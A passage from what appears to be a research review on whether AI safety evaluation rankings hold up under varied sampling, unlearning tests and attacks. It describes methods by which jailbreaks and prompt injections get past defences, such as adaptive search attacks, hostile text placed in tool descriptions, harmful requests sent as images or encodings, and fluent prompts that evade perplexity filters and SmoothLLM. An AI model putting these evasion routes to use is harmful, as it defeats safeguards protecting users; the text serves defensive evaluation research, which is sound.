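Zero leakage is the better goal for hazardous knowledge. A developer who wants to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon does not care whether the model memorised a dangerous answer or worked it out from harmless text. If a retrained model can still work out the answer, matching that model is not safe enough. There may also be no retrained model to compare with, as in the 2025 experiments, which had one for TOFU and MUSE-News but not for WMDP. However, a method can easily reach zero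 leakage by damaging the model, as NPO did on WMDP, so utility needs a separate test.

### The dispute over entropy

An earlier study, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024), showed that sampling exposes supposedly forgotten information. The researchers drew up to 1,024 answers to a question and calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer would leak. They tested a model that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding the model seemed to retain nothing, but the upper limit exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a newer benchmark, uses this kind of sampling as one of its standard tests for recovering forgotten knowledge.

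The upper limit shows how often a model could still leak when no leak appears in the sample. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is 0.29%. At that rate, a user who drew 1,000 answers would have about a 95% chance of seeing a leak.

Scholten and colleagues also found pairs of methods that leaked equally on a TOFU question under greedy decoding but behaved differently when answers were sampled. Across the whole benchmark, though, their five methods ranked in the same order under both kinds of score.

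To reduce leakage from sampling, they added an entropy penalty to NPO. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so the penalty makes answers to forget questions less varied. A smaller, opposite term keeps answers to other questions varied. They also set the temperature to 0 whenever the model was confident enough in its answer. In their tests, the combined method leaked slightly less than NPO on average, and its leakage varied much less.

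Reisizadeh and colleagues criticize this work for measuring single answers rather than how leakage grows over repeated tries. That is only partly fair, since an upper limit M on the probability that one answer leaks also gives an upper limit of 1 − (1 − M)^k on the probability that at least one of k answers leaks. They also object to its use of word overlap to score TOFU answers, although the framework accepts any score. Finally, they argue that the penalty makes a model less varied without making it forget.

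They then tested NPO with an entropy penalty themselves, and it leaked more than plain NPO at every budget. This reverses the order that Scholten and colleagues reported, but the two groups tested different versions of the method. The later version left out the opposite term and the temperature rule, and its learning rate was a tenth of plain NPO's.

The results also suggest that the penalty had little effect. If it had worked, repeated answers to a question would have been nearly identical, and leakage would have barely risen with k. Instead, leakage rose from 24.6% to 76.4%, about as steeply as with plain NPO. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the original method. The third criticism still holds in principle, because a model that gives the same correct answer every time has low entropy but has not forgotten the answer.

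### Extracting memorised text

Research on memorisation offers a way to measure leakage without drawing any samples. The usual test gives a model the start of a training document and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next part exactly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, replaced this with a probability. They multiply the model's probabilities for each token of the true continuation, which gives the chance q of producing the whole passage in one try. Rearranging the formula for repeated tries gives the number of tries n needed for at least a probability p of success:

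n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

In one example, greedy decoding failed because a single token of the true passage ranked second in the model's predictions. Sampling reproduced the passage with probability 16.2%, so 14 tries would give a 90% chance of reproducing it at least once.

On 10,000 passages from the Enron email collection, Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but GPT-Neo leaked more under sampling at every number of tries. This result compares models, not unlearning methods, but it shows that a greedy test can give the wrong order for sampling, whatever the number of tries.

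Greedy decoding does not always understate the risk. For the larger Pythia 2.8B, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages, while sampling could eventually extract 9.04%. But when a passage counted as extracted only if the chance of success was at least even, sampling needed more than 17 tries to match the greedy rate.

A model might also produce a passage by luck if it has enough tries. Hayes and colleagues tested this with emails that Pythia 2.8B had not seen. Within 500,000 tries, the model had a 90% chance of producing 0.3% of these emails, compared with 4.4% of the training passages.

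Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the same method to 200 books and 14 models. They counted a 50-token passage as extracted if the model would produce it at least once in 1,000 tries on average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from a large collection of books, but nearly all of *1984*.

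The threshold can also affect the order of models. For the novel *Sandman Slim*, the table shows the share of the book in passages above each probability.

| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Llama leaks more than Pythia at the lowest of these thresholds but less at the other two. All the shares are tiny, so this reversal has little practical importance.

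Cooper and colleagues argue that the right threshold depends on the purpose. One success in 1,000 tries is good scientific evidence of memorisation, but a court might reasonably ask whether anyone would try that many times. Hayes and colleagues decline to recommend a single number of tries, because a risk that is acceptable for a common phrase may be unacceptable for personal information.

Other researchers have since extended the method. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that do not write strictly from left to right, and *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes it in a set of privacy-auditing tools.

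For unlearning, the exact calculation gives the leakage of a passage at every sampling budget, without the noise that comes from drawing answers. However, it covers only one exact wording. A model can reveal an author's field of work in many different sentences, and leak@k counts all those that its scoring method recognises. The exact calculation therefore suits passwords and copyrighted text better than facts. Even for copyrighted text, it can understate the risk. In later work, Cooper and colleagues found that some passages with only about a 0.1% chance of exact reproduction often came out nearly word for word in a single greedy attempt.

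## Do refusal measures keep their order when the model is sampled differently or more often?

There is less evidence on refusal than on unlearning, and most of it compares models rather than safety measures. Raising the temperature makes models less consistent in what they refuse and changes the order of some models. The most detailed comparison of safety measures across temperatures covers seven models. On one of them, about a quarter of the pairs of measures changed order on two of the three datasets, mostly by small margins.

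### Refusals across seeds and temperatures

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

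Some of these changes were only between a refusal and a hedged, partial answer. On average, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels, but this falls to 17.8% if partial answers count as compliance and to 11.4% if they count as refusals. Consistency also varied by topic. Fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label for 89% of the copyright prompts, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the self-harm prompts.

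The table shows the share of prompts with mixed labels at each temperature, where only the seed varied.

| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | Refusal rate, all temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 79.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 92.5% |

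Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changes the models' order as well as their scores. Llama falls from second most consistent to last and Qwen 3 rises from last to second, so three of the six pairs of models reverse. The swap between Llama and Qwen 2.5 depends on a gap of 0.8 points at temperature 1 and could easily be noise. The swap between Llama and Qwen 3 is less likely to be noise, because the gaps at the two temperatures, 6.9 and 5.2 points, are both more than twice their standard errors.

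However, a model can be consistent without being safe, since one that complied with every request would be perfectly consistent. Gemma was the most consistent of the four but refused least often, and Qwen 3 refused most often. Larsen gives each model's refusal rate only for all temperatures combined, so these results do not show whether the order by refusal rate changes too.

A higher temperature did not always mean more harm either. Llama's rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, possibly because its answers became less coherent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that, across temperatures 0, 0.5 and 0.8, the failure rates of three models barely changed and that of a fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, fell from about 8% to 3%. At temperature 0, gibberish made up 6.1 percentage points of GPT-OSS 20B's 7.8% failure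 rate, so most of the fall must come from fewer gibberish answers.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, used the same method and reports a "systematic re-ranking" of models under repeated sampling, but does not give the ranks. The claim is surprising because drawing more answers makes the estimate of an average failure rate more precise without systematically raising it. Only the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of tries. If the order did change, the cause may have been differences in temperature or scoring, or noise in the smaller test, which drew three answers per prompt.

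*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) makes the stronger claim that more capable models often look safest under greedy decoding but have a larger risk of harmful answers that appears only under sampling. If that risk were large enough, the order of models would reverse between the two tests.

One answer per prompt is often enough to find a model's usual behaviour. In Larsen's tests, a single answer matched the majority label of five answers 97.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 94.2% at temperature 1. But a single answer does not reliably show the worst answer a model might give. Among the prompts that a model fully complied with at least once in 20 answers, a user would typically need only about two tries to get a compliant answer.

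### Batching

Between 5% and 12% of Larsen's prompts had mixed labels at temperature 0, even though greedy decoding should give the same answer every time. Llama gave identical answers across seeds for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%.

The likely cause is rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one greedy decoding picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

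*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies of this effect, all at temperature 0. In the first, on three small models, changing the batch conditions changed 0.51% of safety labels but only 0.14% of labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. This suggested that safety behaviour was unusually fragile.

Later checks weakened that conclusion. One reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the automatic scorer missed. The correction reduced the rate of safety changes to about 0.16%.

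The second study covered 15 models and found that safety and capability labels changed about equally often. The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39%, and the type of safety training did not predict it. Models whose answers changed more overall also changed more of their refusals, with a correlation of 0.91. There were 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance.

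The third study tested whether it matters whose requests share a batch. It found no overall effect, but it could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 points or more. Of the 31 changes with a clear direction, 28 were towards unsafe answers. The sample is small, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

Kadadekar tested the rounding explanation directly by rerunning 55 cases that had changed before. Of these, 22 changed again with standard software, but none did with software that does the arithmetic the same way for any batch.

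None of the four studies ranks safety measures, but the size of the effect suggests that batching can reorder only measures with close scores. In a test with 1,000 prompts, a rate of 0.16% would change one or two labels, and a rate of 2.39% would change about 24. Changing 24 labels could reverse a gap of two points if most of the changes went in the same direction.

### Sampled and fixed safety decisions

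A self-check can reach a different verdict on each try because the model samples its judgement with the same settings as the rest of the answer. A separate, fixed classifier gives the same verdict whenever it sees the same text, so a harmless request that it wrongly blocks stays blocked however often the user sends it. This difference probably explains why the self-check in Zhang and colleagues' tests had a large lead on single answers but lost it when the attacker could try repeatedly.

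The model itself can also make a fixed decision about whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, RGD, in which the model first writes a few tokens greedily. If these match the start of a known refusal, the model continues greedily and the user receives the refusal. Otherwise the software discards the tokens and samples an answer in the usual way. Because the decision uses greedy decoding, repeating the prompt does not change it, apart from small effects such as batching.

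Howard and colleagues tested RGD on seven models, using prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding. With ordinary sampling at temperature 2, 14.5% to 38.2% of these prompts, depending on the model, produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten answers. With RGD, the figure fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%.

They also compared RGD with other measures. LlamaGuard-4 and Shieldstral are separate classifiers, and TPC is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. In this experiment, when any of the three flagged a prompt, the model answered it with greedy decoding. SafeDecoding uses a second, safety-tuned model to steer the first two tokens of the answer, then samples the rest normally. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's greedy refusals that became non-refusals or incoherent text under each measure. WildJailbreak, like XSTest, contains both harmful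 and harmless prompts.

| Measure | XSTest, temperature 1 | XSTest, temperature 2 | WildJailbreak, temperature 1 | WildJailbreak, temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.94 | 7.64 | 1.50 | 7.89 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.79 | 1.98 | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| LlamaGuard-4 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 1.09 | 3.97 |
| Shieldstral | 0.75 | 3.16 | 0.57 | 2.15 |
| TPC | 0.94 | 5.42 | 0.38 | 2.01 |
| RGD | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.96 | 1.46 |

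On each of two datasets, four of the 15 pairs reverse between temperatures 1 and 2. On XSTest, SafeDecoding goes from last at temperature 1 to second at temperature 2. At temperature 1 it does worse than ordinary sampling with no safety measure, but only by about two of 212 prompts, which could be chance. Its 5.7-point lead over ordinary sampling at temperature 2 is much less likely to be chance. On a third dataset, JailbreakBench, most of the measures lose almost nothing at temperature 1, and no pair strictly reverses.

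On WildJailbreak, TPC and Shieldstral lose fewer refusals than RGD at temperature 1 but more at temperature 2. The measures probably fail in different ways. Across the three datasets, RGD left only 2.5% of Llama's refusals to ordinary sampling, but at temperature 2, 40% of the answers sampled this way were not refusals. TPC's losses rise about fivefold from temperature 1 to temperature 2, which may be because it leaves more refusals to ordinary sampling and most of these remain refusals at temperature 1.

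The gaps between TPC and RGD are also small, at about half a point, or four to five prompts. The same swap occurs on WildJailbreak for only one of the other six models. Temperature 2 is also an unusual setting. With Llama's default top-p, nearly every answer at that temperature was gibberish, so Howard and colleagues used a different rule for discarding improbable tokens.

SafeDecoding's strong results at temperature 2 came with a large loss of utility. It answered only 56% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while RGD answered 87%.

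### Shallow and deep refusal training

Refusal training also differs in how much of the answer it affects. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that ordinary safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. A model trained this way usually opens with a refusal, but if sampling produces "Sure" instead, the training does little to steer the rest of the answer back to a refusal. Deeper training aims to make the model refuse even after a compliant opening.

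*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures the depth of safety training by how strongly it suppresses each token of 200 unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the paper's new method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. This shows that training can reach further into an answer, but not how the two methods compare at different temperatures.

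In principle, a difference in depth could reverse the order of two measures. Suppose that at temperature 1 a shallow measure leaves a 1% chance of a compliant opening, after which the answer is always harmful. A deeper measure leaves a 5% chance, but the model then goes back to refusing 70% of the time. If we treat each step as a choice between two tokens, the chances of a harmful answer are as follows.

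| Measure | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Deep | 0.04% | 1.5% | 7.4% |

The shallow measure is better at the two lower temperatures, but the deep one is better at temperature 2. A harmful answer requires one improbable choice under the shallow measure and two under the deep one. As the temperature rises, each choice approaches even odds, so the chance of a harmful answer approaches 50% for the shallow measure and 25% for the deep one.

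*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, found that models with one form of deeper training were weaker when less probable tokens were chosen.

### Comparisons of training methods

Few studies compare several refusal-training methods across temperatures, and those give only limited evidence about whether the methods keep their order. *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games* (2024) varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Its own methods, which train a model against an adversary that writes harmful prompts, stayed safer than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The fine-tuned model's safety fell quickly at very low or very high temperatures. This is evidence that temperature affects some training methods more than others, which is necessary but not sufficient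 for a reversal.

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) tested one training method on two base models. Attack success generally rose with temperature, top-p and the number of candidate tokens, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, attack success rose sharply above temperature 0.8. Because the experiment covered only one training method, it cannot show whether sampling settings change the order of methods.

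*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. It compares four training methods on the same 7-billion-parameter model at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. At temperature 1, PPO and DPO were the safest and ORPO was the least safe. The paper reports that a higher temperature does not necessarily weaken a model's safeguards. Temperature did affect the comparison on factual accuracy, where the fourth method, KTO, did best at low temperatures and DPO gave more accurate answers at high ones.

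## Does a stronger or different attacker change the order?

Changing the kind of attack often changes the order of defences, sometimes by wide margins. Making an attack stronger has a less consistent effect. It usually makes most defences fail almost every time, but it can also separate defences that are tied at zero under a weak attack.

### From static to adaptive attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed sets of attack prompts or general-purpose attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used far more computing power, and most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

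The researchers used four kinds of attack. One uses the model's gradients, so it needs full access to the model. Another trains an attacking language model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five tries for each request. A third has a language model search for a successful attack by revising its earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per task. The fourth kind came from a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best.

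Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are two defences against prompt injection. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which models use tools to do office tasks, succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences. The search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, though not on every model.

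These results do not rank the 12 defences. The researchers followed each defence's original test where they could, so the benchmarks, attacks and definitions of success differ. They warn that the numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". The study therefore shows that the defences' performance collapsed, but it does not show that their order changed.

Something similar happened in research on image classifiers, where Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that one family of defences against manipulated images appeared robust only because the tests were faulty. Croce and Hein introduced a standard set of stronger attacks in 2020. Defences still differed under the stronger tests. According to Nasr and colleagues, training against a fixed set of weak attacks failed, while training that searched for new attacks at every step gave meaningful robustness. Any weak test that favoured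 the first kind of training therefore gave the wrong order for a strong attacker.

### Seven defences on one benchmark

Nasr and colleagues also ran a more uniform test, which does allow a ranking. They applied AgentDojo's static attack and their own search attack to seven defences, using 80 pairs of user task and attacker goal. Protect AI, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that look for injected instructions. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls again.

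| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Llama 3.3 70B, static | Llama 3.3 70B, search | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 35% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 25% | 100% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 31% | 94% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 1% | 61% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 35% | 99% | 75% |
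| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 33% | 82% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 23% | 95% | 71% |

Three of the 21 pairs of defences strictly reverse order on Gemini, and nine do on Llama. Many of these reversals depend on gaps of a few points, and a single task is worth 1.25 points. PIGuard is best or joint best under both attacks on both models, but it cuts the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completes from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would keep their advantage if developers tuned them to raise fewer false alarms.

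The most important change is on Llama, where Model Armor rises from sixth place under the static attack to second under the search attack. It trails the four defences it overtakes by only 2 to 10 points under the static attack, which could be chance, but leads them by 12 to 18 points under the search attack, which is probably a real difference.

One of the defences Model Armor overtakes is MELON, but only if the attacker knows how MELON works. The search attack succeeded against MELON on Llama 76% of the time without any information about its design and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The attack's success rate against Model Armor was 82%.

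On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so its results cannot be used to rank the defences. The search attack succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. Its success rate was higher against Protect AI (81%) than against the undefended model (75%), but the researchers excluded some of the attacker's goals when they scored Protect AI, so the two figures do not cover the same tasks.

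Final success rates also don't show how much work an attacker has to do. On GPT-5 Mini, the rates are similar against sandwiching and MELON, at 69% and 71%. But the search needed only 38 queries to break about a third of the tasks protected by sandwiching, and 110 to break a similar share of those protected by MELON. A developer who can block an attacker after a few dozen attempts has reason to prefer MELON.

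The human competition shows the same difference between one attempt and many. On one version of Gemini, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but participants eventually beat every challenge in the competition. The search attack succeeded on 69% of the 29 competition challenges it was also tested on.

The competition also compared defended and undefended models on the same task. In 17 of the 30 pairings of a defence with a model, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. This is weak evidence that the defences do harm, because each defence was tested on only one task, participants varied in skill, and they may have reused submissions that had worked on the undefended version.

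### Where the attack enters

An attacker can also change the order without extra effort by sending the same attack through a different route. Sakib and colleagues found 35 reversals among 78 pairs of models overall. When they moved hostile text from a tool's output to its description, they found reversals in each of AgentDojo's four task suites, ranging from 38.5% of pairs for travel tasks to 57.7% for workspace tasks.

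The attack route made a large difference for some models. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through tool outputs and 74.6% through descriptions. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with the rate falling from 54.9% through tool outputs to 6.8% through descriptions. Neither route was more dangerous for every model, and the average over all 13 changed much less, from 37.5% to 31.5%.

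The researchers fitted a statistical model to all 6,830 attack attempts to test whether the effect of the attack route differed between AI models. Letting it differ improved the fit by 1,036, when chance alone would improve it by about 12. The effect of the attacker's goal varied even more between AI models.

A model's weaker route was fairly predictable across task suites. When the researchers used three suites to predict it in the fourth, they were right in 76.9% of cases. But the pattern may not hold in other software. Llama 3.3 70B was more vulnerable through tool outputs in every suite of the main experiment, yet in a small test with simpler tasks, attacks on it succeeded 25% of the time through outputs and 75% through descriptions. The main experiment also used a single template for the hostile text, so other wordings could give a different order.

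Sakib and colleagues also included spotlighting when they tested defences on three models and the banking tasks. Repeating the user's request is the same idea as prompt sandwiching.

| Defence | Success through tool outputs | Success through tool descriptions | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
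| Tool filter | 0% | 0% | 27.1% |

Apart from the tool filter, the order reverses between the two routes. However, the rises above the undefended level are under four points and could be due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that neither spotlighting nor repetition helps against hostile tool descriptions.

This is because spotlighting and repetition deal with text that arrives while the model is working, but the model reads a tool's description before it chooses a tool. The filter acts earlier still, by deciding which tools the model sees. Nasr and colleagues left this kind of defence out of their search experiments because the attack was bound to fail on most of their tasks. A stronger attacker would therefore probably not change the filter's place in the order, but the filter would still reduce utility.

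The gap between routes can be even wider for models that accept images. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sent 100 plainly worded harmful requests either as text or as pictures of the text, and counted how many each of three guards blocked.

| Guard | Requests blocked as text | Requests blocked as images |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 100 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 99 | 99 |

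WildGuard and GuardReasoner-VL are practically tied on text, but only GuardReasoner-VL works on images. The other two guards accept only text, so they blocked no images, harmful or harmless.

Testing only the final answers can miss this difference if the underlying model is cautious. With InternVL3-8B as the model, the system refused 100 of the image requests with GuardReasoner-VL and 91 with a text-only guard. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of its system's 100 refusals, but all 91 refusals in the other system came from the model itself. On Pixtral 12B, which refuses less, attacks through images succeeded 60% of the time with no guard, 59% and 61% with the text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

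### What the defence is allowed to read

Some attacks disguise a harmful request by encoding it. A tester has both the encoded prompt and the plain request, but a deployed defence receives only the encoded prompt. If the tester gives the defence the plain request, this removes the disguise, and the attack has in effect already failed.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues found that this choice can account for almost all of a defence's apparent benefit. They studied ECSO, which makes the model check its first answer and, if necessary, rewrite it using a caption of the attached image. ECSO does nothing without an image, so the researchers attached an unrelated picture. With the picture added, ECSO seemed to cut the success rate of one encoded attack on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite from 68% to 5%. When ECSO received only what the attacker had sent, the rate fell by 3 points, which could have been chance.

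That was the largest effect in the study. In six of the seven combinations of model and attack, the plain request added 18 to 60 points to ECSO's apparent benefit. To rule out changes in the hosted models over time, the researchers repeated four of the seven in a single session and still found differences of 23 to 49 points.

On two open models, they then compared ECSO with WildGuard, which was placed in front of the model, and SemanticSmooth, which rewrites the prompt in several ways and chooses among the resulting answers. Each cell of the table gives the attack success rate first when the defence receives the plain request, then when it receives the attack as sent.

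| Defence | InternVL3, code encoding | InternVL3, logic encoding | Pixtral, code encoding | Pixtral, logic encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1% → 48% | 1% → 25% | 1% → 44% | 1% → 31% |
| ECSO | 12% → 48% | 26% → 43% | 29% → 52% | 35% → 47% |
| SemanticSmooth | 3% → 2% | 33% → 30% | 3% → 2% | 49% → 47% |

WildGuard comes first in every column when the defences read the plain request. When they read the attack as sent, SemanticSmooth beats WildGuard by 46 and 42 points on the code encoding, where WildGuard had led by only two points. The unrealistic plain-request test therefore mainly hides a large difference. On the logic encoding, WildGuard stays first, but its lead over SemanticSmooth shrinks from 32 points to 5 on InternVL3 and from 48 to 16 on Pixtral.

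ECSO and SemanticSmooth also swap places on InternVL3 with the logic encoding. That result is less certain, because the gaps are 7 and 13 points on 100 requests. ECSO was also tested with an unrelated image attached, while the other defences were not, and attaching the image alone moved the undefended model's score by 11 points.

The size of the distortion depends on how the defence uses the plain request. WildGuard bases its whole verdict on that request, but SemanticSmooth uses it only to choose among answers the model has already written to the disguised prompt, so access to the request makes almost no difference there.

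The researchers expected the plain request to help ECSO recognise harmful answers, but giving it only to the recognition step had no significant effect. Giving it only to the step that writes the new answer cut attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the overall effect was large. At that step, the model was answering a plain harmful request instead of the disguised attack, and it was more likely to refuse the plain request.

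Zhang, Guan and colleagues also inspected the code of four other testing programs and a widely used benchmark. Several stored the plain request next to the disguised one, which makes the mistake easy to make. But they found no other published result that the mistake had inflated, so there is little evidence about how often it has affected rankings.

### Different kinds of jailbreak

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared defences under more controlled conditions. They began with 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences, then chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models and gave each a fixed budget of 5 to 80 queries per request. A request counted as a failure if any of those queries produced a harmful answer.

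The table shows results for four input filters on the model Vicuna. The attack called Adaptive uses a fixed template here, so it is static despite its name.

| Filter | Adaptive | DSN | Refusal | SeqBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 1% | 94% | 100% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 57% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 18% | 18% | 17% | 26% | 62% |
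| WildGuard | 0% | 3% | 2% | 23% | 60% |

Five of the six pairs of filters change order between at least two of the attacks. Two of these reversals depend on gaps of two points, but others are far too large to be noise. The perplexity filter, which rejects improbable-looking text, is 59 points better than Prompt Guard 2 against DSN and 94 points worse against Refusal. WildGuard beats GPT-OSS-Safeguard against all five attacks on Vicuna, but does worse against ReNeLLM on GPT-3.5 (72% compared with 64%).

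An attack that is neither strong nor adaptive can still defeat a defence if it lacks the feature that the defence looks for. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences against 100 publicly available jailbreak prompts written in fluent language. In earlier research, nearly 90% of the strings from one automated attack looked improbable enough for a perplexity filter to catch. The filter caught none of the fluent prompts in 3,000 tests.

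SmoothLLM, another of the six, shows why one defence can be excellent against some attacks and useless against others. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the results. If the attack fails on a single copy with probability α, and the copies are independent, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N − t),

where the sum runs over every t from N/2, rounded up, to N. With 11 copies, an α of 90% gives the defence a 99.97% chance of success, and an α of 10% gives it a 0.03% chance. Voting therefore magnifies whatever happens to a single copy. Some automated attacks depend on an exact string of characters, so a few changes break them and α is high. A fluent request still makes sense with a few spelling mistakes, so α is low. Pratap and colleagues found that SmoothLLM's character changes actually increased attack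 success on their prompts.

The order depends on the attack, so a ranking based on an average over several attacks depends on which ones the tester includes. Luo and Han ranked output filters by their average percentage reduction in attack success across the five attacks and two models. WildGuard averaged 70.8% and Llama Guard 3 averaged 67.0%. Without SeqBreak, which Llama Guard 3 hardly ever stopped, Llama Guard 3 would lead by 83.0% to 79.1%. Both averages are valid, but each is useful only to a developer who expects a similar mix of attacks.

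The ranking of models also depends on the attack. The Adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests to Llama 2 and 100% of requests to Llama 3, while DSN succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 2 and 30% to Llama 3. The DSN result is partly due to the test setup, because Luo and Han had generated three of the five DSN attack strings on Llama 2, which tailored the attack to that model but not to Llama 3.

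### Settings within one attack

Even a single attack has settings that the tester must choose. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured how much those choices matter. They tested nine configurations of PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly revises its requests to another, and 36 of bijection learning, which uses an invented encoding. They used the same 100 harmful requests for each configuration.

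To measure how far the best configuration differs from a typical one, they calculate

(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate.

This is 0 if every configuration works equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. They also report union coverage, the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

| Attack and model | Best configuration | Mean of all configurations | Union coverage |
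|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% |

Which model is safer depends on the attack, but not on which of the three summaries a tester uses. Mistral is safer than Qwen against PAIR but less safe against bijection learning. Mistral does better in all nine PAIR configurations, so varying PAIR's settings alone would not have revealed the reversal.

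Comparing models under different attack settings can produce a false order. Bijection learning has two settings, and with one fixed, its success rate against Mistral ranged from 49% to 81% depending on the other. Reporting the 49% result for Mistral alongside the best result for Qwen, 52%, would make Mistral look slightly safer. With the best configuration for each model, the attack succeeded 29 percentage points more often against Mistral. Developers could make the same mistake by testing a new defence against one configuration and taking an older defence's score from a paper that used another.

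For bijection learning, union coverage gives the attacker 36 tries at each request, while the score for a single configuration allows only one, so some of the increase could come from repeated sampling rather than the variety of the attacks. Maple and colleagues would need to run the best configuration 36 times to separate these effects.

### Combined defences

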